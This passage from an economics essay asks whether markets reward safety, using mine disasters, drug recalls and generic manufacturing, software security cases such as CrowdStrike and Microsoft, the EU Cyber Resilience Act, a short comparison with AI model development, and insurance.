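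The mine operators evidently knew how to work more safely but had not thought it worth the lost output. Their choice makes commercial sense. In the earlier example of two firms, care cost 2% of revenue and was already unprofitable for a firm that could not lose more than its assets of 100. If care costs closer to 11%, it is profitable only for a firm that stands to lose much more from an accident.

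Li (2020), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, reached a similar conclusion about a US mine-safety law passed in 2006. The lost productivity was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. A law might still be worth having if it prevents rare disasters that aren't included in counts of ordinary injuries, but a mine that adopted the same precautions voluntarily would probably have lost money compared with its rivals.

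### Putting safety records in front of investors

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. Its owner, Massey Energy, had received more than 600 citations for safety violations there in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a news site run by Columbia University's climate school. A senator from West Virginia responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law that Congress was then drafting.

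*Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), a rule from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, requires listed companies to include violations, penalties and deaths at their mines in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate report when they receive certain serious orders from mine inspectors.

This information was already public elsewhere, so the rule was a useful experiment in changing who was likely to see a mine's safety record without changing what anyone could find out. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the rule relative to the others, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

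Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 owners registered with the regulator and measured citations per hour of inspection. This measure adjusts for the extra time inspectors may have spent at some mines after Upper Big Branch, since more inspection usually means more citations.

Investors reacted to the filings. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order. Inspectors issue these orders when a hazard could kill or seriously hurt miners before it is fixed. For a company worth $2 billion, the loss would be nearly $8 million, while the largest fine for a single violation was then $220,000. Managers may therefore have cared more about the filing than the fine.

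Because Massey was a listed company, its disaster may also have alarmed the boards and shareholders of other listed companies more than it alarmed the owners of private mines. If so, injuries at listed companies' mines would have fallen faster even without the rule. Still, injuries fell by 13% and productivity by 0.9%, a smaller loss of productivity relative to the fall in injuries than after nearby disasters. Mines may have made the easiest improvements first. They changed how they operated while keeping the same owners, so the improvement came from adaptation rather than selection.

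### What happened to Massey and Vale?

Massey did not survive as an independent company, but its shareholders came out ahead. The shares fell by about 11% the day after the explosion and kept falling into the summer. The company lost $167 million in 2010, after making a profit of $104 million in 2009. In January 2011 Alpha Natural Resources, a rival coal company, agreed to buy Massey for $7.1 billion, or about $69 a share, compared with about $55 just before the explosion.

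Alpha wanted Massey's large reserves of steelmaking coal, which had become much more expensive. It also inherited the legal consequences of the disaster. In December 2011 it agreed with federal prosecutors to spend $209 million on fines, compensation and safety improvements, about 3% of what it had paid for Massey. Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive at the time of the explosion, later spent a year in prison for conspiring to violate safety rules.

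The takeover may have improved safety at Massey's mines. Alpha promised to retrain Massey's miners in its own safety programme, and it permanently closed Upper Big Branch. A careful firm can spread its habits much faster by taking over another company than by growing on its own. But Alpha had taken on a lot of debt to buy Massey, and its reputation for safety did not keep it from going bankrupt in 2015, after coal prices collapsed.

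The Brazilian company Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, is still independent after a much deadlier accident. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people, most of them Vale's employees and contractors. Just over three years earlier, in 2015, a dam at Samarco, which Vale owned jointly with the mining group BHP, had collapsed and killed 19 people.

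Vale's shares fell by 24% on the first day of trading in São Paulo after Brumadinho, cutting its market value by about $19 billion. The company booked $7.4 billion in costs from the disaster in 2019 and made a loss for the year. In 2021 it agreed to a further settlement of 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, to repair the damage and compensate the state of Minas Gerais. These sums are far larger than what Union Carbide paid for Bhopal, where many more people died.

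| | Massey Energy | Vale |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 29 (2010) | 270 (2019) |
| First-day fall in shares | About 11% | 24% |
| Production or sales before | About 37 million tons of coal sold in 2009 | 385 million tonnes of iron ore in 2018 |
| Production or sales after | About 37 million tons in 2010, helped by an acquisition | 302 million tonnes in 2019, about 336 million in 2025 |
| Share price later | Takeover price about 25% higher than before the disaster | More than 50% higher than before by the end of 2020 |
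| Ownership | Alpha bought it in 2011 | Still an independent listed company |

Vale's production fell by a fifth because it stopped work near similar dams and because courts and regulators closed some of its mines. Customers did not cause the fall, since steelmakers still needed the ore. The shortage helped push up the price of ore, so Vale's revenue rose in 2019, from $36.6 billion to $37.6 billion.

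Higher ore prices also account for much of the recovery in Vale's shares, so the disaster may still have cost shareholders money. Without the disaster, Vale could have sold another 80 million tonnes a year, though at lower prices. In early 2026 the shares were still above their pre-disaster price in reais, but close to it in dollars because the Brazilian currency had weakened.

Rival iron ore producers also gained from the higher prices. Those with dangerous dams gained as much as those with safe ones, and all of them would have gained the same amount if a flood had closed Vale's mines.

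## Does the drug market reward safe medicines and careful manufacturing?

A dangerous medicine harms the drug company's own customers, so the company has more reason to fear losing sales than a mine or a chemical plant does. How much more depends on whether the medicine is branded or generic. A branded medicine has one maker, usually protected by a patent, and sells for far more than it costs to make. A generic is a copy that other companies can sell once the patent expires, often for very little. About 90% of US prescriptions are for generics, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026).

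### What do recalls cost?

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied how recalls of drugs and cars affected share prices. Shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of a recall, such as destroying or repairing the faulty products. The rest of the loss could come from lost trust, which is the penalty that keeps firms honest in Klein and Leffler's theory. But competitors' shares tended to fall too, so careful rivals did not seem to benefit.

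Later research cast doubt on parts of this. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls with corrected data and found little sign of a significant loss. For drugs, researchers disagree more about why the losses occur. David Dranove and Chris Olsen concluded that shares fell after announcements of dangerous side effects largely because investors expected stricter regulation.

Large companies can absorb these losses more easily. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) found that shareholders lost more when the company was small, and less when the drug had substitutes.

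### Tylenol and Vioxx

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's best-selling painkiller. The company recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of roughly $100 million. The economist Mark Mitchell estimated that Johnson & Johnson's shareholders lost $1.24 billion, or 14% of the company's value. That is about twelve times the cost of the recall, which fits Jarrell and Peltzman's finding.

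Tylenol won back most of its customers within a year, after Johnson & Johnson introduced packaging that would reveal tampering. The company's total sales rose even in 1982, the year of the poisonings, because Tylenol made up less than a tenth of them. People often cite the case as an example of how responsible behaviour pays, but it offers little evidence of how the market treats careless firms, because the poisoner tampered with the bottles after they left the factory.

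Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx is a better test, because the danger came from the drug itself. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and kept selling Vioxx. It withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after another trial showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Vioxx was one of 14 prescription drugs that companies had withdrawn in the US since 1996, according to *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (Zhang, 2006).

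| | Tylenol | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| Before | About 35% of the US market for non-prescription painkillers | Sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11% of Merck's total |
| Just after | About 8% of the market | No sales, and Merck's shares fell 27% in a day |
| Later | About 30% of the market within a year | Merck's shares were above their earlier price by the end of 2007 |

Merck's shareholders lost about $27 billion on the day the company withdrew Vioxx. The loss of future profits from the drug and the expected lawsuits could account for much of that, so it isn't clear that doctors or patients lost trust in Merck's other medicines. Sales of those medicines grew from about $20 billion in 2003 to $22 billion in 2005.

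Merck later paid about $6.6 billion in settlements over Vioxx: $4.85 billion for patients' lawsuits, $950 million for government charges over its marketing and $830 million for shareholders' claims. It had taken in roughly $10 billion in revenue from the drug in the four years after the first warning. Merck also had large legal fees and the cost of making and marketing Vioxx, but it is not obvious that it would have been richer if it had withdrawn the drug in 2000.

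### Why doesn't a better generic factory pay?

*Testimony of Marta E. Wosińska, Ph.D* (2025) explains that high margins encourage makers of branded drugs to invest in quality and spare capacity, because any interruption costs them a lot of profit. A generic manufacturer that earns a cent or two on each pill loses much less when production stops.

The way Americans pay for generics pushes prices down further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certifies that a generic is equivalent to the branded drug, so a pharmacist can substitute any approved version. Insurers typically pay the pharmacy the same amount whichever version it buys, and they often pay a hospital one sum for a patient's whole treatment. Pharmacies and hospitals therefore keep whatever they save by choosing the cheapest version.

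Suppose two factories make the same injectable drug, one for $1.00 a vial and a more careful one for $1.10. A hospital that uses 10,000 vials a year saves $1,000 by choosing the cheaper factory. Suppose also that the cheaper factory fails to deliver in one year out of ten and the careful one in one year out of fifty, and that each failure costs the hospital $20,000 in staff time and expensive substitutes. Choosing the careful factory would reduce those costs by an average of $1,600 a year, which is more than the extra $1,000 for the vials. But if the hospital can't tell which factory is which, it will pay only $1.00. The careful factory must then lose money on every vial, lose the contract or cut its spending on quality.

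This is the problem of hidden quality that Akerlof described, but here the buyers are professionals. Wosińska reports that four buying groups purchase over 90% of the generics sold through pharmacies, and that the three largest hospital buying groups represent over 80% of hospital beds. These buyers usually don't know which factory made a drug or how well it is run, according to the FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), the report of a government task force. They therefore can't judge drugs as expertly as airlines judge aircraft. FDA inspections look for breaches of the minimum standard and do not measure how far a factory exceeds it.

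Contracts give manufacturers little extra reason to be reliable. Some let a buyer leave as soon as another company offers a lower price, and penalties for failing to deliver are generally weak. The FDA task force concluded that a manufacturer that neglects its factory and then has to stop production may lose only some revenue and reputation for a while.

### From cheap drugs to shortages

Cost-cutting can reduce quality in several ways. A company may put off replacing old equipment or buy cheaper ingredients. Wosińska notes that a generic production line may switch among 20 to 30 products a year, and that a badly managed switch can contaminate one drug with another. When inspectors or the company discover a serious problem, production may have to stop.

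In most markets, competitors produce more when a shortage raises prices, but generic drug manufacturers often can't. The task force cites research showing that 40% of generic markets had only one manufacturer. Drug factories typically run at over 80% of capacity, and expanding or modernising one can take more than a year and cost over $100 million. A careful manufacturer may therefore have too little to sell when a rival fails, as Airbus did after Boeing's failures.

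Woodcock and Wosinska, then both at the FDA, blamed economic incentives for shortages of sterile injectables, which are especially hard to make. Of the 251 drugs that went into shortage in 2011, 73% were sterile injectables. The later task force studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Half had been on the market for about 35 years or more, and the median price of the injectables was $11.05 in the year before they went into shortage.

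Poor manufacturing quality is a leading cause of drug shortages. It accounted for 62% of them between 2013 and 2017, according to *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* (Thakur, 2026). *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) attributes 42% of new shortages from 2022 to 2024 to quality problems or manufacturing delays, and 32% to rising demand. Price matters too. Wosińska cites a report that 11% of drugs costing under $1 were in shortage, and 1% of those costing at least $500. But cheap drugs tend to be old, so price may not explain the whole difference.

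The Indian company Intas made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found torn and shredded records at its factory, and Intas halted production. The following May, 70% of the 27 leading cancer centres in a survey were short of cisplatin.

A factory with such a large share of the market is hard for a regulator to punish. Thakur cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the FDA had exempted some drugs from import bans to prevent shortages. ProPublica found more than 600 later complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The complaints don't prove that the drugs caused the harm. Still, a manufacturer that expects an exemption has less reason to fix its factory.

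### Does price competition harm patients?

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) tests whether competition leads companies to relax their standards. According to Mendoza College of Business, the study examined 939 recalls at 64 companies, starting in 2002. Drugs with more competitors had more recalls for serious manufacturing faults, where companies have little choice about whether to act, but fewer for minor faults, where managers have more discretion.

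If competition only made quality worse, both kinds of recall should have become more common. The difference suggests that companies under pressure also avoid recalls when they can. A count of all recalls could therefore make a careless company look better than it is, just as a count of injuries can make an employer look safer when its workers are afraid to report them.

In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) looked for harm to patients. They used drug labels to identify where each generic was made, then matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. They compared the number of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisations, disabilities and deaths, reported to the FDA for matched drugs made in different places.

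According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, the comparison covered 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies. The number of serious events was 54% higher for the drugs from emerging economies. Older generics accounted for the entire difference, which fits the theory because they have usually faced price competition for longer.

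India's drug makers reject the study. Their trade body argues in Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region-dependent* that adverse-event reports cannot prove a drug caused the harm and do not show how many people took it. The US generic makers' association, AAM (2026), argues that the reports are no basis for comparing product quality because the FDA has said they cannot be used to estimate how often adverse events occur.

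Technology Networks' *Generic Drugs Produced in India Linked to More Severe Adverse Events* reports that the researchers adjusted for the volume of each drug sold, which answers part of the criticism. Ball (2025) also argues in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that random errors in the reports would tend to hide a difference between countries rather than create one. But the errors may not be random. Ball's experiments found that pharmacists and consumers trust Indian drugs less than American ones, so they might be quicker to report a problem with an Indian drug. However, distrust does not easily explain why they would do this only for older generics. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that cost-cutting harms some patients, but the 54% figure is uncertain.

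### How long can a company hide bad manufacturing?

Dinesh Thakur joined Ranbaxy, one of India's largest generic manufacturers, in 2003 and discovered that it was selling adulterated drugs to American patients. He reported this to the FDA in 2005. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million.

Ranbaxy's annual sales roughly doubled during the investigation, from about $1.2 billion in 2005 to $2.3 billion in 2012, although the FDA banned imports of about 30 of its drugs in 2008. Spread over the eight years between Thakur's report and the guilty plea, the $500 million penalty comes to about $63 million a year, or a little under 4% of sales. Leaving aside the cost of the import ban, poor manufacturing could have been profitable despite the penalty if it saved Ranbaxy more than that each year.

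The penalty also fell partly on Ranbaxy's new owner instead of the family that had concealed its problems. In 2008 the founding family sold its stake of about 35% to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo for roughly $2.4 billion. Daiichi paid about $4.6 billion in total for a little under two thirds of Ranbaxy, and later agreed to sell its stake to another Indian company, Sun Pharma, in a deal that valued all of Ranbaxy at about $3.2 billion. After that agreement, a tribunal ordered the family to pay Daiichi about $500 million for the concealment.

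Thakur thinks the case deterred few others. He says many problems in recent FDA warning letters to Indian manufacturers are much like those he saw at Ranbaxy.

### Could ratings reward better factories?

The 2019 task force recommended rating factories on how mature their quality management is, so that buyers could pay more for reliable supplies. Seven years later, buyers still have no such ratings. The FDA's *CDER Quality Management Maturity* describes a voluntary programme that the agency is still setting up. The agency assessed nine sites in 2024, began a second round in 2025 and planned to include up to nine more sites in 2026.

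The first assessments found large differences between sites. Each site received scores out of 5 in areas such as management's commitment to quality and employees' freedom to raise problems. In Twum's results, one site scored between 2.2 and 2.7 in every area, while another scored between 4.4 and 4.9. The scores come closer to measuring safety culture than recall counts do. But Twum identifies the sites only by letters, so a hospital can't use the scores to choose a supplier. The programme also accepts only volunteer sites whose latest inspection found no problem requiring official action, according to the Federal Register (2026), so it probably misses the worst factories.

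Ball and colleagues tested responses to public ratings in experiments with thousands of participants. Consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug made in China or India to a three-star drug made in the US or Canada. But choosing between labels in an experiment is easier than changing what a pharmacy stocks. Thakur opposes grading generics because patients can't act on the grades. The companies that manage drug benefits for insurers decide which versions a plan covers. Ratings would have to influence those companies and the large buying groups, which may still prefer the lowest price.

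Testing the drugs themselves could also help. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would buy more medicines from pharmacies and wholesalers, test them and publish the results. Roy reports that the agency has not said how many drugs it will test, how often, or what it will do about bad ones beyond posting the results.

### What does approval before sale add?

The market usually penalizes a company after customers have been hurt, but premarket approval requires the company to show that its medicine is acceptably safe and effective before earning any money from it. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, list such restrictions among the rules that strengthen the incentives from product liability, along with recalls and controls on how people use a product. The financial pressure to meet the approval requirement can be severe. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on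 firms and their competitors* found that shareholders lost more when a company abandoned a drug in advanced trials than when it withdrew one already on sale.

Approval still misses some dangers. A trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000. But if the side effect is a heart attack, which many people have anyway, researchers can learn almost nothing from one extra case. Vioxx passed its approval trials, but a later trial ended its sales. That trial followed about 2,600 people for up to three years, and there were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking Vioxx, compared with 26 among those taking a placebo.

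For generics, approval can weaken the reward for quality because it guarantees a minimum standard but also gives buyers a reason to treat every approved version as the same. Ball traces the problem to the 1984 law that created the modern approval route for generics, because it rests on the assumption that a copy of a safe drug will remain safe whoever makes it. But two companies can follow the same design with very different equipment, suppliers and training.

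Inspectors therefore have to catch what buyers can't see, but the FDA has usually warned foreign factories weeks or months ahead. When it inspected some Indian factories without notice in a pilot programme, the odds of the worst result were nearly 250% higher than in earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. India's drug makers point out that only 11% of FDA inspections of Indian companies in 2024 had the worst result, down from 23% in 2014. If the same increase applied across India and every inspection in 2024 had been announced, surprise inspections would have raised the 11% to about 30%.

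## Do software buyers reward secure products?

Unlike drug companies, software companies have mostly not needed a regulator's approval to sell a product, and they can fix it after it is sold. The fix, called a patch, removes a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker steal data, take over a computer or stop it working.

### Why ship first and fix later?

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) blames insecurity at least as much on bad incentives as on bad engineering. In its cash machine example, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) attributes this to moral hazard, arguing that bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would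 take complaints seriously.

Software companies also have reason to neglect security because speed matters so much to them. A program often becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can exchange files and other companies write add-ons for it. Switching to another program is expensive. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while later copies cost almost nothing. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so Anderson thought it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

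A made-up example shows how a company that launches early with security flaws can keep its lead long enough to fix them. Suppose a program is worth $10 a year to each user, plus $1 for every million other users. A careless company launches a year early and signs up 10 million people, and security flaws cost each of them $3 a year. Its program is worth about 10 + 10 − 3 = $17 a year to each user. A secure rival then launches with no users. Nobody switches, because its program would be worth only $10 a year to the first person who did. If all 10 million switched together, each would gain $3 a year. But if converting files and learning the new program costs each user $15, recovering that would take five years, and by then the first company may well have fixed the flaws.

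Anderson cites a result from network economics that a customer base is worth what it would cost those customers to leave. In the example, leaving would cost them $150 million, and the flaws do $30 million of harm a year. If launching early decides who wins the customers, it would be profitable even for a company that compensated every user, as long as it fixed the flaws within five years. Most companies don't compensate users, because their licences disclaim liability. Anderson and Moore conclude that vendors have passed most software risks on to other people.

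A company that sells an operating system also has to attract developers, and security restrictions make their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security, and most programs for Windows NT ran with privileges that made its access controls irrelevant. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, describe a common pattern in which companies neglect security at the start and add it once they dominate the market. Microsoft's history fits this pattern, since Windows already ran on more than 90% of personal computers when Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features.

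Buyers can't easily reward the more careful vendor because they can't tell which one it is. Vendors often don't know how secure their own software is either. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A vendor that tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so it has probably missed the attacker's bug and could still suffer a break-in. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently a slip, but the conclusion is the same.)

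Some buyers would have little reason to pay for security even if they could tell which products were secure. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer from viruses but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon.

### What do flaws and break-ins cost?

Investors penalise software companies slightly for vulnerabilities. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal studied 147 announcements of vulnerabilities between 1999 and 2004. The vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average, a loss of $860 million. Those figures imply an average company worth over $140 billion, so very large companies such as Microsoft must account for much of the loss in dollars. In percentage terms, vendors lost more if they were small or had many competitors. This fits Anderson's account, because their customers can leave more easily. Vendors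 also lost more if the flaw was severe or they had no patch ready.

Companies that use software also lose money when attackers break in. In *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on listed US companies from 2005 to 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal data. The companies' shares fell 0.84% on average over three days, a loss of $495 million for a company with the sample's average value of $59 billion.

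The team's later presentation, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020), includes 307 attacks on 224 companies, but its share-price results cover only 165 attacks. Share prices fell 1.1% when attackers took financial data such as card numbers. The 47 attacks that exposed only other kinds of data had no clear effect. Share prices fell 4 percentage points more at companies whose boards had not been monitoring risk. This difference looks like a penalty for carelessness, but it is only marginally significant.

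Customers seem to have reacted as well. After attacks that exposed financial data, sales growth at the affected companies was about 3 percentage points lower over three years than at similar companies, mainly among large companies and retailers, though this result is also marginal. Competitors did not obviously benefit. Their shares fell by 0.37% on average, perhaps because investors realised that these companies could be attacked too.

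In the presentation, the researchers attribute 99% of the fall in market value to lost reputation and other causes besides direct costs. That figure deserves little weight. They selected the 75 attacks because the shares had fallen, and they had information about direct costs for only 21 of them.

Some studies find that cyberattacks lower a company's share price, while others find no effect or even gains. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, therefore looked at company accounts, comparing the company attacked in each of 338 incidents with a similar company. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, reduced operating profit three and four quarters later. Data breaches caused no lasting fall in operating profit, though companies invested more afterwards and took on more debt and other liabilities.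 The effects probably differ because ransomware stops a company's own work, while a data breach mostly harms the people whose details it exposes.

Companies adapt after a cyberattack. Kamiya and colleagues found that their boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk. But most of these companies had bought the vulnerable software from another company, and their losses affect its maker only if they sue or switch to another supplier.

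### Does competition speed up repairs?

Vendors that use the same code may share a vulnerability. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that vendors patched a flaw sooner when more of their competitors shared it. They also patched sooner when companies in other markets shared it, probably because the first patch shows attackers where to look in the other vendors' products.

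Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found that web browser makers patched faster when the market was more concentrated, although the effect was weaker for a very dominant company. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so a company with more users has more to lose if they leave, but a company with hardly any competitors has less reason to worry about losing them.

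Anderson and Moore describe research showing that vendors fixed flaws faster after public disclosure, though attacks also increased. All these studies measure how vendors respond once someone has found a flaw, so they can't show whether competition makes vendors more careful before release. The advantage of launching first suggests that competition may make them less careful.

### CrowdStrike after the 2024 outage

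CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. It had sent the update to all its customers at once. Trying it on a small group first would have been easy and would have limited the damage. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion from the outage.

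CrowdStrike's shares fell 36% in about two weeks after its faulty software update in July 2024, though technology shares in general were also falling by the end of that time. CrowdStrike's shares recovered within about six months. The company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, less than half a percentage point below the earlier rate, but sales of new subscriptions suffered more.

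| Quarter ending | Revenue growth over a year | Annual subscription revenue added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 35% | $223 million |
| October 2024 | 29% | $153 million |
| October 2025 | 22% | $265 million |
| October 2026 | 28% | $419 million |

CrowdStrike added 31% less subscription revenue in the first full quarter after its July 2024 outage than in the same quarter a year earlier. Its growth had been slowing before the outage, so the outage explains only part of the decline. Revenue growth also slowed at SentinelOne, a smaller competitor, from 33% in the quarter of the outage to 22% a year later.

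CrowdStrike bore part of the penalty through discounts, offering customers free use of more Falcon products. This reduced its revenue for a while but gave customers more to replace if they left. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the company's recent growth to customers consolidating on Falcon through its flexible licences.

CrowdStrike probably kept its customers partly because switching is difficult. Replacing its Falcon software means removing it from every computer, installing and testing another product, and retraining the security staff, with a risk of attack during the changeover. But customers may also have stayed because Falcon was good at stopping attacks, and the retention rate is consistent with either explanation.

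CrowdStrike lost few customers, and lawsuits have not added a large penalty. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue most of its claims, including one of gross negligence, to which the limit might not apply. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026.

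24/7 Wall St. put CrowdStrike's market value at about $235 billion in November 2026, compared with roughly $83 billion just before the outage. Even if Delta recovered all the losses it claims, the payment would equal about 0.2% of the company's value. That same month, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, for $43.9 billion in shares, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). CrowdStrike grew after the outage, though it might have grown even faster without it.

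### Microsoft's security culture

An official review examined Microsoft's security culture directly, which is rare. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft digital key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed activity logs. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate".

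Microsoft had started a programme of reforms in November 2023 and expanded it after the report. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review and linked part of its executives' pay to it. It also gave more customers detailed logs at no extra charge. It said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme.

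These measure effort, and it is harder to tell whether the company's products became safer. In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after a first patch did not fully fix them.

Customers kept buying from Microsoft, whose revenue rose by 15% to $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Revenue from Azure, its cloud computing service, rose by 34%. Demand for AI drove much of that growth, so some customers may still have bought less than they otherwise would have. But there was no sign that customers left in large numbers, or that the government whose email the hackers had read did so.

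Leaving Microsoft is harder than leaving CrowdStrike, because a large organisation may depend on Microsoft for email, documents, passwords and operating systems that all work together. Microsoft has encouraged this dependence. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the company had given US agencies free security upgrades a few years earlier, knowing they would find it hard to switch once the free period ended. A company with customers this dependent can earn money by selling protection against weaknesses in its own products. Microsoft's reforms are a case of adaptation, and the pressure seems to have come more from officials and bad publicity than from lost sales.

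Buyers can punish carelessness severely when switching is easy. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 hackers used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Websites could buy certificates elsewhere, and the browser makers, a few expert companies, made the decision to reject DigiNotar for all their users.

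### What does the Cyber Resilience Act change?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of selling most software and connected devices there, though it leaves out many purely online services. Only some of it applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide more detail within 72 hours.

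The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products with security in mind, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and usually provide free security updates for at least five years. Companies that break these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. These fines also take effect only then, so regulators cannot yet use them to enforce the reporting duty.

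The Act could help careful companies by delaying their careless rivals. In the earlier example, the first company won by launching a year before its product was secure. If the law prevents that, the second company no longer loses the market by taking the time to secure its product. This can work even if customers don't recognise better security. A separate EU directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective software.

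The Act does less to reward companies that exceed the minimum. Manufacturers will assess most products themselves, and every product that passes will carry the same CE mark, so buyers won't be able to tell from the mark which products are more secure than required. Some riskier products will need an outside assessor. After studying the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, Anderson warned that vendors who pay for an evaluation can look for the most lenient evaluator.

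### How similar are AI models?

AI models have several of the features that lead software companies to ship first and fix problems later. Developers spend heavily before the first sale, buyers can't judge how safe a model is by using it, and the developer may not know all its weaknesses either. Developers' terms of service limit their liability. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also change it after release.

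For now, customers are less tied to a particular AI model than they were to Windows. A business that uses a model over the internet can often switch by changing a little code, although it has to test its product again. A model's answers also don't become more useful just because other people use the model. An early lead should therefore be easier to lose, and a customer who dislikes a developer's safety record has less reason to stay. But customers can just as easily leave a careful developer whose model is less capable. Switching becomes harder as businesses build AI agents around one developer's tools or store years of work with it.

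Fixing a model is also less certain than patching a program. A programmer can often trace a vulnerability to particular lines of code and correct them. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so retraining may remove a fault in the cases the developer tested but leave it in others. If the developer has published those numbers for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Shipping first and fixing later is worse for the public when the fix may not work, and worse still if someone uses the first version to cause irreversible harm.

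## When do insurers and safety ratings make safety pay?

Many of the buyers described so far can't tell a careful company from a careless one, but outside experts sometimes can. Insurers use what they learn about a company to set its premium, and rating bodies use it to assign a grade that customers can see. A higher premium or a lower grade can cost a careless company money even in years without an accident.

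### How can insurance reduce harm?

Insurers lose money if coverage makes their customers careless (moral hazard), so they try to influence how customers behave. They can charge risk-based premiums, inspect customers' sites, refuse to cover anyone who skips certain precautions, and fund research into safer methods. They can also set a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer pays.

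A deductible works better when accidents are more frequent. In the earlier example, care costs a firm 2 a year and cuts its yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the deductible must exceed 133 before care saves the firm money, and a firm with assets of 100 can't pay that much. If accidents were twenty times as likely and a twentieth as harmful, a deductible of 7 would be enough.

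Past claims are a poor guide to rare accidents, because even a careless firm can go many years without one. An insurer that covers rare disasters therefore has to find out how a firm works before anything goes wrong. Airline insurers seem to do little of this, since an airline's premiums mostly depend on the industry's record until that airline has a crash.

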